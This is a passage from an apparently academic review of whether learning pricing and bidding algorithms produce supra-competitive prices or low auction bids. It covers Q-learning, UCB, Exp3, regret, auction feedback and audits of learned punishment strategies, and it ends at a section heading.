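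The result can apply to sellers that remember past prices, such as one that runs a separate domination-avoiding learner for each pair of previous prices. It therefore excludes Q-learning sellers for some reason other than their memory of past prices.

### Why low regret is not enough

It would be simpler to require that sellers have low regret, the usual test of a good learning algorithm. External regret is the gap between what a seller earned and what it would have earned by charging the single best price in every round, if the rival's prices had stayed the same:

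$$\text{Reg}(T) = \max_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t(a_t)$$

An algorithm has no external regret if this gap, divided by the number of rounds, shrinks to zero. Nisan and Zerah prove that two such algorithms can still keep prices as high as one likes.

Their proof uses a market in which production costs nothing, every customer must buy from one of the two sellers, and the Nash price is 2. The sellers mostly charge a high price together and occasionally charge a much higher one together. For example, suppose that in every eleven rounds both charge 3 ten times and 30 once. They split the customers each time, so each earns 10 × 1.5 + 15 = 30. The best fixed price for either seller would have been about 26.75, which would have won nearly all the customers in the round at 30 but almost none in the others, earning about 25.8 in total. Always charging 2.7 would have earned about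 18. No fixed price would have earned more than 30, so neither seller has any external regret.

Each could still do better by replacing only its 3s. Charging 2.56 in those ten rounds would earn about 1.56 each time instead of 1.50, and the profit from the round at 30 would not change. Internal regret, also called swap regret, measures missed gains of this kind. Nisan and Zerah prove that any algorithm without internal regret is domination-avoiding.

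The example shows what the weaker guarantee permits, but standard algorithms may not behave this way. The proof only needs some pair of no-regret algorithms to follow the pattern, and designers could build such a pair on purpose. When Nisan and Zerah ran two standard algorithms, multiplicative weights and follow-the-perturbed-leader, for a million rounds in the market of Calvano and colleagues, prices fell to the Nash level. How high prices can go also depends on demand. Bichler and colleagues searched two small markets for the patterns furthest from the Nash price that leave no external regret. They found only prices close to the Nash price when demand was linear, but much higher prices when all demand went to the cheapest seller.

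### Seven learners against each other

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test. Before turning to language models, it tested seven standard learners as competing sellers. Each learner played every other learner and a copy of itself, for a total of 28 pairs, and each pair played ten runs of ten million rounds. The seller with the lower price gets all 1,000 units of demand, and the two split it equally if their prices match. Each unit costs the seller 0.10, and sellers choose among 21 prices from 0.10 to 0.36, the most that buyers will pay. The Nash equilibrium prices are 0.100, 0.113 and 0.126.

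After each round, three of the seven learners use the rival's price to calculate what each of the 21 prices would have earned. The other four don't do this calculation: Exp3, UCB, an algorithm that minimises internal regret, and PPO (a widely used reinforcement learning method).

In 25 of the 28 pairs, the final market price was one of the Nash prices. The clearest exception was UCB against itself, at about 0.343. Bichler and colleagues report this as an index of 0.93, measured from cost to the price ceiling. Measuring from the Nash price, as other papers in this literature do, gives about the same figure here. The other two were UCB against PPO, at 0.166, and PPO against a learner that forecasts the rival's next price and responds to it, at 0.219.

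UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to each price's average profit, larger for prices it has tried less often, and charges the price with the highest total. Unlike Exp3, it doesn't randomise, so two copies can easily end up choosing the same prices at the same time. In the extreme case, they always charge the same price, and each only ever earns the profit from half the market. That profit is 130 at a price of 0.36 but only 13 at 0.126, so the highest price looks best. Undercutting by one step to 0.347 would earn 247, but neither copy ever undercuts the other. The earlier paper by Bichler and colleagues attributes a similar explanation to Hansen and co-authors, who found that UCB sellers explore in a correlated way when their profits contain little noise.

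A small change in how a seller explores can move prices from one end of the range to the other, which supports the claim that particular learning rules cause the problem. In the earlier experiments, pairing UCB with any different algorithm brought prices close to the Nash level, so variety among sellers' algorithms seemed to be enough to keep prices near that level. The round robin weakens that conclusion, because two of its three exceptions are pairs of different learners. Variety may also be scarce in practice if competing sellers buy their software from the same supplier.

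The pairs differed much more in speed than in where they ended up:

| Learners in the pair that calculate the profit from every price | Number of pairs | Rounds until prices stayed competitive |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | 10,000 or fewer |
| One | 12 | median of about 50,000 |
| Neither | 10 | median of about 640,000 |

The slowest competitive pair, two copies of the algorithm that minimises internal regret, needed about four million rounds.

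### Is a learning rule a kind of built-in knowledge?

The fast learners are weak evidence against built-in knowledge, because they need cost and demand information to calculate what the other 20 prices would have earned. Bichler and colleagues point out that even without seeing the rival's price, sellers could infer a lot from their own sales, in much the same way as the downward-demand sellers of Asker and colleagues did. Standard learners don't make these inferences because they treat the 21 prices as unrelated options. Much of the gap between 10,000 and 640,000 rounds therefore comes from lacking information that a designer could easily have supplied.

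Slow learners such as Exp3 are a better test. Exp3 contains no facts about demand, costs or competitors, so its rule isn't built-in knowledge in the sense used here, and a change in demand can't make the rule false. Its designers still supply the list of prices it chooses from. Nisan and Zerah's guarantee requires that list to reach down to the Nash price, and a seller whose lowest option is well above that price cannot learn to charge less. But a designer can make the list long without knowing the Nash price.

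Choosing a domination-avoiding learner still reflects a judgement about which outcomes are good. The theorem applies to every finite game, including social dilemmas such as the lake fishery. If each day's catch depends only on that day's choices, restraint is strictly dominated, so domination-avoiding boats will almost always overfish. The same property that protects buyers in a market therefore leads to a bad outcome in the fishery. Nisan and Zerah say that in areas such as navigation and resource allocation, designers may want agents that learn to cooperate. Someone must know which kind of game the agents are playing before calling one learner better than another, although the agents need not know.

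### Who pays while the sellers learn

A long-run guarantee does little to help buyers if the long run takes years. The earlier paper by Bichler and colleagues cites a 2018 report that the average product price on Amazon changed once every ten minutes. At that pace, 10,000 rounds take about ten weeks, 50,000 take almost a year, and 640,000 take about 12 years. Costs, products and competitors would change long before the slow learners settled.

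Much of the delay comes from exploration, which a seller without a model cannot avoid. Under the schedule used in the round robin, Exp3 still picks a price at random about 6 percent of the time after 10,000 rounds. If it explored less, it would risk abandoning a good price after a few unlucky results, as Asker and colleagues' own-action sellers did.

During this period, buyers face prices above the competitive level, and slow sellers lose sales to faster rivals. In 2,000-round contests against Exp3, UCB, PPO and the algorithm that minimises internal regret, a pricing agent run by a language model took 71 to 72 percent of the sellers' combined profit, mostly by undercutting. Buyers kept 72 to 84 percent of the total gains from trade, compared with 95 percent when two copies of that agent competed.

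Sutton's argument doesn't remove this cost. Cheaper computation let AlphaZero play millions of practice games, but it doesn't give a shop more customers to test prices on. A firm could let its program practise in a simulated market at no cost to buyers, but it would have to specify how customers respond to prices and how rivals behave. The program would still depend on a model of demand, and would learn any mistakes in it.

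## The case for changing the feedback instead of the agent

Building in knowledge and choosing a better learner both change the agent. The third view is that designers should leave the agents as they are and change their feedback or the rules instead. Auctions are a good test of this view because the operator sets the payment rule, sees every bid and decides what to tell the bidders.

### Two ways to charge the winner

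In a sealed-bid auction, bidders submit bids without seeing each other's, and the highest bid wins. The winner pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the highest losing bid in a second-price auction.

Suppose an advertising slot is worth 1.00 to a bidder whose only rival bids 0.40. A bid of 0.70 gains 0.30 in a first-price auction and 0.60 in a second-price auction. Lowering the bid to 0.45 raises the first-price gain to 0.55, but the second-price gain stays at 0.60. A second-price bidder can therefore bid what the slot is worth, while a first-price bidder has to guess how low it can bid and still win.

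In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) ran both formats with two Q-learning bidders. The item is worth 1 to each bidder in every auction. They choose among 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95, and a coin toss decides ties. The bidders have no memory of earlier auctions, so each keeps one estimate per bid. The learning rate is 0.05 and the discount factor is 0.99. As in the experiments of Asker and colleagues, high starting estimates make the bidders try every bid early on. They also bid at random in 2.5 percent of auctions at first, and less often later.

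Each format had 1,000 runs of a million auctions each. A million rounds would take a shop years, but Banchio and Skrzypacz estimate that the New York Times website alone sells more than 25 million ad slots a day.

In a single auction of either format, both bidders bidding 0.95 is an equilibrium. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, point out that 0.90 is also an equilibrium in the first-price format. If both bid 0.90, each wins half the time and earns 0.05 on average. A bidder that moved up to 0.95 would win every time but still earn 0.05. The auctioneer should therefore collect at least 0.90 in either format.

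The second-price auctions did bring in 0.95, but the first-price auctions averaged 0.24, with large differences between runs. The low bids helped the bidders and hurt the auctioneer, just as high prices helped the sellers and hurt the buyers.

### How bids fall and stay low

Suppose both first-price bidders bid 0.30, so each wins half the auctions and earns 0.35 on average. One tries 0.35, wins every time, earns 0.65 and stays there. The other now earns nothing, so it tries different bids until it also reaches 0.35. Each then earns 0.325 on average, less than before. Their estimates for 0.30 still largely reflect the time when the rival bid 0.30 too, so both gradually return to bidding 0.30. Banchio and Mantegazza describe the same problem of outdated estimates for prices.

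Outdated estimates alone don't explain why second-price auctions avoid bad equilibria, so Banchio and Skrzypacz tested several possible reasons. One is that second-price bidders have a bid that is best whatever the rival does. To test this, they made the winner pay a weighted average of the two bids. With any weight on the winner's own bid, no single bid is best against every rival bid, but the bidders still always reached competitive bids when that weight was small.

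Another possibility is that profitable bids are harder to find in the first-price format. When both bidders bid 0.35, any higher bid is profitable in a second-price auction, but only those below 0.65 are in a first-price one. Banchio and Skrzypacz removed most of this difference by letting bidders explore only neighbouring bids, and the results hardly changed. They also started both formats at a low bid of 0.40 and found that, with enough exploration, second-price bids climbed back to the top while first-price bids stayed low.

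The best-supported explanation is that a first-price auction rewards winning narrowly. Suppose a bidder who values the item at 1 is bidding 0.95 when its rival drops to 0.20. In a second-price auction, the higher bidder pays 0.20 and has no reason to change its bid. In a first-price auction, it earns 0.05 but could earn 0.75 by bidding 0.25, so it lowers its bid too. The next time the two bids match, they are likely to be low. When Banchio and Skrzypacz biased exploration towards low bids, bids fell below the equilibrium in second-price auctions as well.

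Bids rarely fall all the way to 0.05 because bidders give up on the lowest bids early in learning, while the rival is still bidding more or less at random. At that stage, a bid of 0.50 wins about half the time and a bid of 0.05 almost never wins. Banchio and Skrzypacz confirmed this by adding bids between −0.30 and 0, which amount to staying out of the auction. A bid of 0.05 then won more often during the random phase, and more pairs settled on very low bids.

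Some changes to the rules therefore do little to raise bids. One is a reserve price, the minimum the auctioneer will accept. With a reserve of 0.20, the first-price outcomes looked much like the original ones with everything below 0.20 cut off. Bidding below the reserve also gave bidders another way to stay out, which made it easier for them to settle on low bids just above it.

### One auction with more feedback

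The remedy that worked was telling first-price bidders their rival's bid after each auction. The bidders used this information to make counterfactual updates for all 19 bids. In 500 runs, bids returned to about 0.90.

Suppose both bidders have just moved from 0.30 to 0.35. A bidder that learns its rival bid 0.35 can work out what each of its own bids would have earned:

| Own bid | Result against 0.35 | Payoff |
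|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | loses | 0 |
| 0.35 | ties | 0.325 on average |
| 0.40 | wins | 0.60 |
| 0.45 | wins | 0.55 |
| 0.95 | wins | 0.05 |

Say its estimate for 0.30 is 1.0 higher than its estimate for 0.40. Without the report, the bidder revises only its estimate for 0.35, so this gap doesn't change. With the report, it revises both estimates. Each keeps 95 percent of its old value and gains 5 percent of the new payoff plus a term for future profit. That term is the same for every bid, so it cancels out of the gap:

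$$0.95 \times 1.0 + 0.05 \times (0 - 0.60) = 0.92$$

If the rival stays at 0.35, then after 20 auctions the bidder's estimate for 0.40 is higher than its outdated estimate for 0.30, so it no longer goes back to 0.30.

By the same calculation, a bidder whose rival bids any $b$ below 0.90 earns more by bidding one step higher ($0.95-b$) than by tying ($(1-b)/2$ on average), so bids rise. At 0.90 both choices earn 0.05, and bids stop rising. In the simulations, bids occasionally dropped when both bidders happened to experiment with low bids at once, then climbed back.

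Google made a similar change in 2019, when its Ad Manager exchange began telling bidders the minimum bid that would have won. The exchange switched from second-price to first-price auctions at the same time, so comparing revenue before and after cannot isolate the effect of the feedback. Bichler and colleagues add that advertising budgets were shifting then and that exchanges switched formats on different dates.

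### Feedback needs knowledge to be useful

The report raised bids only because the bidders could work out what it implied. To calculate the payoffs in the table from "the rival bid 0.35", a bidder must know that the highest bid wins, that the winner pays its own bid and that the item is worth 1. It must also assume that its rival would have bid 0.35 regardless of its own bid. A standard Q-learner has none of this knowledge, so it could receive the same report after every auction and still revise only one estimate at a time.

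Knowledge is also of limited use without the report. A bidder that loses at 0.30 can infer that every lower bid would have lost too, but not whether 0.40 would have won. If it wins at 0.40, it can infer that 0.45 would have earned 0.55, but not whether 0.35 would have won. In both cases it doesn't know the payoff of the nearby bid that might have been better. One-sided inferences like these might still raise bids, since they helped the sellers who knew only that demand slopes downward, but Banchio and Skrzypacz did not test them.

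Feedback and built-in knowledge are therefore complements, and changing the feedback works only if the agent has some built-in knowledge. This knowledge is easier to get right in an auction than in a pricing market, because the auctioneer announces the payment rule, whereas a seller has to estimate how customers respond to prices. The designer can build in the payment rule, which stays fixed, and have the auctioneer report the rival's bid, which changes each time.

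An auctioneer could go further and report the payoff of every possible bid, so that bidders wouldn't need to know the payment rule. But the auctioneer would have to know what the item is worth to each bidder, which bidders usually keep private. For auctions where bidding one's true value is the best strategy, Banchio and Mantegazza prove that sufficient feedback removes the link between the learners' errors, and they work out the minimum a designer must disclose.

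### Other uses of the report

Bidders may also use the report in ways that lower bids. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that owners could switch to learners that remember recent bids, which would let bidders take turns winning at low prices. In theory, patient bidders can sustain this most easily in the second-price format, where it requires a discount factor of only about 0.03 with 19 possible bids, compared with about 0.6 in the first-price format. The second-price format could thus be the more vulnerable one when learners have memory, even though it best resists learners without it.

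The evidence on memory is mixed. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2026) compares Q-learning bidders with and without a memory of the last winning bid. Memory raised average revenue by about 0.04, from roughly 0.8, when the item was always worth 1, but lowered it by about 0.10, from roughly 0.5, when values varied from auction to auction. Remembering the last bid also gives each bidder many more estimates to learn in the same number of auctions, so the drop is not clear evidence of collusion.

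The report may also be false. *Do Not Trust The Auctioneer* (2026) studies first-price auctions in which a losing bidder sees either the highest real bid or a fake one, whichever is higher. Suppose a bidder loses at 0.30 to a real bid of 0.35 and the auctioneer reports 0.60. The bidder concludes that 0.40 would have lost and that its best bid would have been 0.65. In fact, a bid of 0.40 would have won and earned it 0.60. The bidder understands the rules correctly, but the false report still pushes its bids up. The auctioneer gains without changing who wins or how the winner's payment is set. An auctioneer that wants higher bids therefore has a reason to both share information and distort it.

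### Other learners bid higher

Bichler and colleagues question whether first-price auctions need the remedy. They reproduced the low bids with the same two bidders, then changed the learners. They ran each version 100 times for 500,000 auctions.

The low bids depended heavily on the starting estimates. When the estimates began at zero and the bidders explored at a constant rate of 2.5 percent, bids reached the equilibrium. With the original high starting estimates and the same exploration rate, bids cycled and often returned to low levels. Reducing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.25 also brought bids closer to equilibrium. Bichler and colleagues suggest that bidders can get stuck at low bids more easily when estimates are high. Revenue also rose when the two Q-learners had different settings or when there were more than two bidders.

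Two bidders using Exp3, the randomising algorithm that also did well in pricing, reached equilibrium quickly. A Q-learner facing an Exp3 bidder also reached equilibrium, but more slowly. So did most other combinations, including those with Thompson sampling. That algorithm draws a plausible payoff for each bid, given the results so far, and makes the bid with the highest draw. The main exception was again UCB, whose bids stayed low against a copy of itself and against some Q-learners.

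These results support the case for a better learner, and theory partly supports it too. Bichler and colleagues cite a proof by Deng and co-authors that mean-based learners such as Exp3 reach equilibrium in this kind of auction if at least two bidders share the highest value. Nisan and Zerah's broader theorem doesn't help here, because no bid in a first-price auction is strictly dominated. Any two losing bids both earn zero, and the one bid that never loses outright earns very little when the rival bids low.

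Low revenue in a first-price auction may come from what the bidders are maximising rather than from a failure to learn. Bichler and colleagues note that the firms that bid for advertisers often try to maximise return on spending, $(v-p)/p$ for an item worth $v$ at price $p$, instead of profit. Suppose two bidders have values equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the minimum bid is 0.05. Under the paper's formulas, a profit-maximising bidder with a value of 1 bids about 0.50 in equilibrium, and a return-maximising one bids about 0.25. In a second-price auction, both types would bid their full value. An auctioneer who saw bids at a quarter of value might suspect collusion, but telling bidders what their rivals bid would probably not raise the bids, since these bidders are already maximising their return.

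### The better format depends on the bidders

Rawat observes that the case against first-price auctions came entirely from experiments with Q-learning, although large ad platforms mostly use pacing programs. These spread a fixed budget over many auctions, lowering their bids when they have spent too fast and raising them when they have spent too slowly. Rawat ran six experiments with different kinds of bidders, varying the format, the number of bidders and the learners' settings together. Revenue in the pacing experiments is the total for 1,000 auctions with values on a different scale, so only the percentages are comparable across rows:

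| Bidders | First-price revenue | Second-price revenue | First-price relative to second-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, fixed value | 0.819 | 0.813 | +0.8% |
| Q-learning, varying values | 0.432 | 0.486 | −11.0% |
| LinUCB (a version of UCB that uses information about each auction) | 0.411 | 0.507 | −19.0% |
| Thompson sampling | 0.486 | 0.532 | −8.7% |
| Pacing, multiplicative adjustment | 4,441 | 4,073 | +9.0% |
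| Pacing, additive adjustment | 4,109 | 3,193 | +28.7% |

The first row comes from different settings than Banchio and Skrzypacz used, so it does not show that their result fails to replicate. It averages over 1,024 runs, half of them with four bidders and half with a reserve price of 0.50. Rawat's bidders also began by choosing entirely at random and gradually became less random over 90 percent of the run, which probably explains why their starting estimates made so little difference. The low bids reported in 2022 therefore seem to require a combination of few bidders, patience, high starting estimates and little random exploration.

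In all four experiments without budgets, the number of bidders affected revenue more than anything else Rawat varied. With a fixed value, going from two bidders to four raised revenue by 21 percent of the average, while the auction format made almost no difference. With pacing programs, budget size mattered most. These results support the third view's claim that conditions outside the agent matter more than its settings. They also weaken the argument for any single format, since the ranking of formats reverses when pacing programs replace learners.

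One of Rawat's results goes against the feedback remedy. When the value was fixed, bidders that revised their estimates for every bid brought in about 0.07 less revenue than bidders that revised only one. By Rawat's coefficients, the difference was about 0.03 in first-price auctions and 0.11 in second-price ones. The likely reason is that the allowed bids ran from 0 to 1.00 in steps of 0.10. In a second-price auction against a rival bidding 1.00, every bid earns zero. A bidder that can work this out has no reason to bid high, and its low bid then sets the price. In a first-price auction with two bidders, the wider steps let bids stop climbing at 0.80 instead of 0.90. Banchio and Skrzypacz had kept their highest bid below the item's value so that bidders would never be indifferent in this way.

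## Are high prices a failure to learn or a learned strategy?

Suppose two sellers in the market of Calvano and colleagues both charge 1.775. The demand formula implies that either could earn more in the current round by cutting its price to about 1.60. If the sellers don't cut because they don't know this, accurate knowledge of demand should bring prices down. If they hold back because each expects the other to retaliate, knowing the demand curve gives them no new reason to cut, and understanding each other better could even help keep prices high.

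*Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) is a later version of their reply to Asker and colleagues. It calls high prices genuine collusion when sellers avoid price cuts because they anticipate retaliation, and spurious collusion when sellers are missing a chance to earn more. Much of the dispute over built-in knowledge depends on which of these the simulations produce.

### What follows a forced price cut

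The main evidence for a learned strategy comes from the 2020 experiment. After two sellers had settled, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to undercut for a single round, then let it return to its learned policy. The other seller cut its own price in the next round, and both prices usually took five to seven rounds to climb back. The forced cut raised the first seller's profit initially but lowered it afterwards. In more than 95 percent of cases, it reduced that seller's discounted profits overall, typically by 3 to 4 percent.

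Sellers that had settled on a price of 1.78 responded to almost any cut, large or small, by dropping to about 1.54. Even after a small cut to 1.74, both prices therefore fell much further before recovering. Calvano and colleagues argue that punishment explains this extra fall, because prices that were simply drifting back to 1.78 would not first move further away from it.

Retaliation can only deter a seller that gives weight to later profits. In the same experiment, lowering the discount factor to 0.35 reduced the share of extra profit that sellers captured from over 80 percent to 16 percent. Sellers without memory, which cannot react to a rival's last price, also captured little.

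Calvano and colleagues (2023) use this dependence on patience to separate the two kinds of collusion. Their sellers remembered only the previous round and competed in a market where the cheapest seller makes all the sales. Sellers that explored at random priced competitively when they were impatient and captured over 80 percent of monopoly profits when they were patient. Sellers with optimistic starting values charged high prices even with a discount factor close to zero, when no future loss could have deterred them from undercutting. When a seller was forced to cut its price, patient sellers that had explored at random punished the cut, but impatient sellers with optimistic starting values did not.

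Newer learners also produce both kinds of high prices. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, 36 percent of forced one-round cuts by soft actor-critic sellers were unprofitable. After these cuts, the two sellers matched each other's low price and then raised prices together in small steps. The profitable cuts typically raised profit by only hundredths of a percent, but that figure spreads the effect of one cut over 100 rounds, so it does not measure what a seller could earn by undercutting repeatedly. PPO sellers captured over 80 percent of the extra profit within about 5,000 rounds, but they charged high prices whatever their rival did.

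### High prices without any threat

Sellers can end up with high prices even when they have no information that a rival exists, and so cannot be punishing it. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) studies two learners that repeatedly choose a high or a low price and track only the average payoff from each price. Suppose each earns 0.6 when both charge the high price and 0.3 when both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the seller with the lower price earns 1 and the other earns nothing.

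If the rival's choices are unrelated to its own, a seller finds that the low price has the higher average payoff. Now suppose that, whichever price it charges, its rival charges the same in a fraction $s$ of those rounds. The averages become:

$$\text{high price: } 0.6\,s \qquad\qquad \text{low price: } 0.3\,s + (1-s)$$

The high price looks better once $s$ is above about 0.77. The sellers then keep choosing it, although each would earn more by undercutting. Douglas and colleagues prove that two identical learners with no randomness always end up at the high price, while learners that keep exploring at a constant rate never do in the long run. If exploration fades over time, the outcome depends on which choices happen to coincide early on. Banning pricing programs from reacting to competitors' prices would therefore not rule out high prices.

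Learners that explore independently can also switch between cooperation and defection at about the same time, which Banchio and Mantegazza call spontaneous coupling. It arises from the outdated estimates that draw sellers back to a high price after a price war. The errors in these estimates are correlated across agents because each agent's payoff depends on what both do.

They demonstrate this with two Q-learners that each start with two dollars and decide whether to put them into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor $g$ between 1 and 2, and the agents split it equally. When $g$ is 1.8 and the other agent invests, an agent earns 3.8 by keeping its money and 3.6 by investing. If the other agent doesn't invest, it earns 2 by keeping its money and 1.8 by investing. Keeping the money is therefore always better, yet the two learners invest most of the time, with occasional periods when both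 keep their money.

An observer could mistake such a spell for a price war that punishes a cheat. But these agents have no memory of earlier rounds, so they cannot be retaliating. For agents with identical starting estimates, Banchio and Mantegazza calculate that the cycles can persist only if the exploration rate is below

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}}$$

This is about 18 percent when $g$ is 1.2 and 67 percent when $g$ is 1.8.

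Sellers with memory can also fail to learn that undercutting pays. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) proves that Q-learning sellers whose estimates all start at zero have some chance of charging the same high price in every round of exploration. Because they never try undercutting, they stay at that price when exploration ends. They can get stuck at the competitive price in the same way. The paper also identifies learned Q-tables that make sellers punish undercutting, for example by switching permanently to low prices, which is an equilibrium if sellers are patient enough. In theory, then, the same type of learner can keep prices high either because it never learned that undercutting pays or because it learned to punish it, and only examining trained sellers can show which is common.

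### Sellers also retaliate against price rises

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises, like price cuts, set off price wars among Q-learning sellers. This is surprising because a seller gains customers when its rival charges more, so it seems to have no reason to punish the rise. Some sellers settled on outcomes worse than the Nash equilibrium and penalised moves away from them. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) also reports a price war after a forced price rise, and suggests that the sellers may simply be returning to their usual price after a shock.

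Calvano and colleagues reply that algorithms that retaliate against price rises as well as cuts are still genuinely colluding, because the standard threats in game theory can respond to any departure from the agreed price, up or down. Epivent and Lambin accept that an equilibrium can include this behaviour. Retaliation against price rises is therefore a reason to doubt collusion, but it doesn't rule it out. It matters more whether the algorithms' response makes undercutting unprofitable.

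### An audit of 1,024 pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this on the 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers whose mean index was 0.668. They trained each pair for two million rounds, then froze the policies by switching off learning and exploration, so that the test would measure only what the sellers had already learned. A frozen policy is a table that lists one price for each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices.

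The frozen sellers reproduced the 2020 pattern. After one seller was forced to cut its price, the rival lowered its own in 1,013 pairs, by 0.303 on average, and 98 percent of pairs returned to their earlier prices. The cut raised the forced seller's discounted profit by 0.035 in the first round and lowered it by 0.208 in later rounds. It was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs.

But when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival dropped its price to about 1.51 in 960 pairs of sellers, and prices then recovered in the same way. The tables explain the recovery. When both are fixed, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair, and there are only 225 possible pairs, so prices must eventually repeat. In 914 of the 1,024 cases, every starting point led to the same final price or cycle, so prices would have returned there after any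 disturbance.

Calvano and colleagues had seen the same return to earlier prices in 92 percent of their sessions and took it as evidence that sellers restart cooperation after a punishment. To check how strong this evidence is, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the test on tables filled with random numbers. The random tables returned to their earlier prices 70 percent of the time and took about 14 rounds, while trained pairs returned 99 percent of the time and took 5. Training makes the return faster and more reliable, but a return alone is weak evidence of punishment. The extra fall after a small cut is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because a lookup table can jump to any price and doesn't have to drift smoothly back.

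Another test matched each seller with a scripted rival that would cooperate until undercut and then charge the Nash price permanently. The rival started at a cooperative price, but 77 percent of sellers undercut it within four rounds. They had evidently not learned a general rule that undercutting brings retaliation. They could still have learned how the partner they trained with reacts, because the scripted rival may have put them in situations they rarely met in training.

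The tables were detailed enough to represent a punishing strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two by hand in the same 225-entry format, and both worked as intended.

### The best deviation from a frozen partner

A forced one-round cut tests only one way to deviate. Against a frozen partner, a seller faces an environment with fixed rules, so it is possible to calculate the best policy exactly. Let $a$ and $b$ be the last prices of the seller and its partner, and let $f(a,b)$ be the next price in the partner's table. The most the seller can earn from that point on, in discounted profit, is:

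$$V(a,b)=\max_p\left[\pi\big(p,f(a,b)\big)+0.95\,V\big(p,f(a,b)\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit from charging $p$ in the current round. The last term is the value of the situation that this choice leads to, including the partner's reaction. Each of the 225 situations has its own equation, and dynamic programming solves them together, for example by starting with any guess for the values and applying the formula repeatedly until they stop changing.

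The best policy earned 17.5 percent more on average than the seller's learned policy, with a median of 16.2 percent. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were playing a best response to their partner, and both sellers were doing so in only one pair.

This is compatible with the loss from a one-round cut. After a forced cut, the seller returns to its learned table and takes part in the price war that follows. A seller that plans ahead can choose every later price with the partner's next move in mind, and might keep undercutting while the partner tries to raise its price again. The partner's reaction therefore makes a single unplanned cut unprofitable but does not deter a well-planned series of cuts.

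Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because neither seller tries the deviations that would be profitable. The 17.5 percent measures this missed gain. In a live market, a seller might gain a different amount, because the other seller could learn and change its table.

### Partners and strangers

If sellers had learned a general strategy for sustaining high prices, it should also work with other sellers trained the same way. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched frozen sellers from different pairs 2,000 times, and the index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. Sellers from pairs that had settled on the same price did no better, at 0.138, because they had learned different ways of returning to that price after a disturbance.

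*Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) supports the idea that a stable pairing matters, with an experiment that randomised which sellers faced each other. But high prices can survive a change of partner if the designer limits what sellers observe. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), sellers that saw only their own last price kept prices high against unfamiliar rivals. Once its learning is frozen, such a seller cannot react to a rival's price cut, so its high price cannot depend on punishment.

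### How much of the original claim survives

Calvano and colleagues had already checked for missed opportunities. In about half of their sessions, both sellers were playing a best response along the path of prices they had settled on, and the average loss from imperfect play was 0.2 percent. These results are hard to reconcile with the figure of one pair in 1,024.

Differences in training account for part of the gap. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs until their policies were stable, as in the original experiment, the average gain from the best deviation fell to 10.4 percent. They attribute most of the remaining difference to the 2020 calculation, which they believe checked only one-time price changes followed by a return to the learned policy. Calvano and colleagues say the calculation compared the learned policy with the best response to the rival's final policy.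 If so, the rest of the gap is unexplained. Five pairs are also too few to settle the question.

The fall in prices when sellers meet new partners may also be temporary. When Calvano and colleagues matched sellers with new partners and let them keep learning, the extra profit fell from 85 to about 20 percent, then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. That recovery still took tens of thousands of rounds, or many months for a shop that changes its price every ten minutes. Changing sellers' partners can therefore lower prices for a while, but the changes would have to be repeated to keep prices low.

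*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), a separate audit, supports the original interpretation, concluding that Q-learning sellers do learn to punish in this pricing game, though not in a trading game. The two findings conflict less than their wording suggests, because a seller can respond to undercutting in a way that hurts its rival without making every deviation unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that the response deters one-round price cuts but call the deterrence incomplete, and the current evidence best supports that description.

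### Which sellers would knowledge help?

Nisan and Zerah attribute the difference between competitive and collusive learners to foresight. They compare a domination-avoiding learner to a child who fails the marshmallow test by eating one sweet immediately instead of waiting for two. If such a short-sighted seller stays at a price that a rival could profitably undercut, it is making a mistake. Knowledge of demand can correct that mistake, as it did for the sellers in Asker and colleagues' study that gave no weight to the future.

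The effect of knowledge on a patient seller, one that values future profit, depends on how its rival behaves. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* describes small language models trained by reinforcement learning to set prices against a tit-for-tat rival, which answers each move in kind. Patient models learned to charge the monopoly price, while those that considered only the current round undercut to the Nash price. Undercutting this rival costs a patient seller more than it gains, so a patient seller that knew the rival's strategy would keep its price high. If it instead knew the frozen table of a typical partner in the audit, it would find a profitable way to undercut that partner.

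If both sellers understood each other this well, they could replace their accidental coordination with threats that actually deter undercutting. Nisan and Zerah therefore expect that "sufficiently clever" agents could collude. Asker and colleagues gave patient sellers full counterfactuals, and prices stayed high. Calvano and colleagues think these sellers were already colluding. But the sellers still had to learn how a rival would react, so their high prices could also come from wrong estimates of its reaction. Calculating each seller's best deviation while holding its rival's strategy fixed would help separate the two explanations.

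## When the built-in economic model is wrong

The sellers that reached the Nash price in Asker and colleagues' study knew the true demand function. A real firm has to estimate demand from its sales records, and the designer of its pricing software decides what the estimate includes. Many designers leave out competitors. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-Competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, cite an estimate that only 2.4 percent of sellers of best-selling products on Amazon ran pricing programs that considered competitors' prices.

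A plausible demand model can produce the high prices that knowledge of demand was supposed to prevent. One such model contains only the firm's own price. It might still account for competition, because sales data from a competitive market already reflect what competitors do. *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2015) examines this conjecture for two sellers who each fit demand to their own past prices and sales. Depending on what the sellers knew beforehand and how they estimated the rest, prices could reach the Nash price, the monopoly price, or many other levels determined by the starting conditions. At some of these levels, both sellers earned more than at the Nash price.

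### Why customers look more loyal than they are
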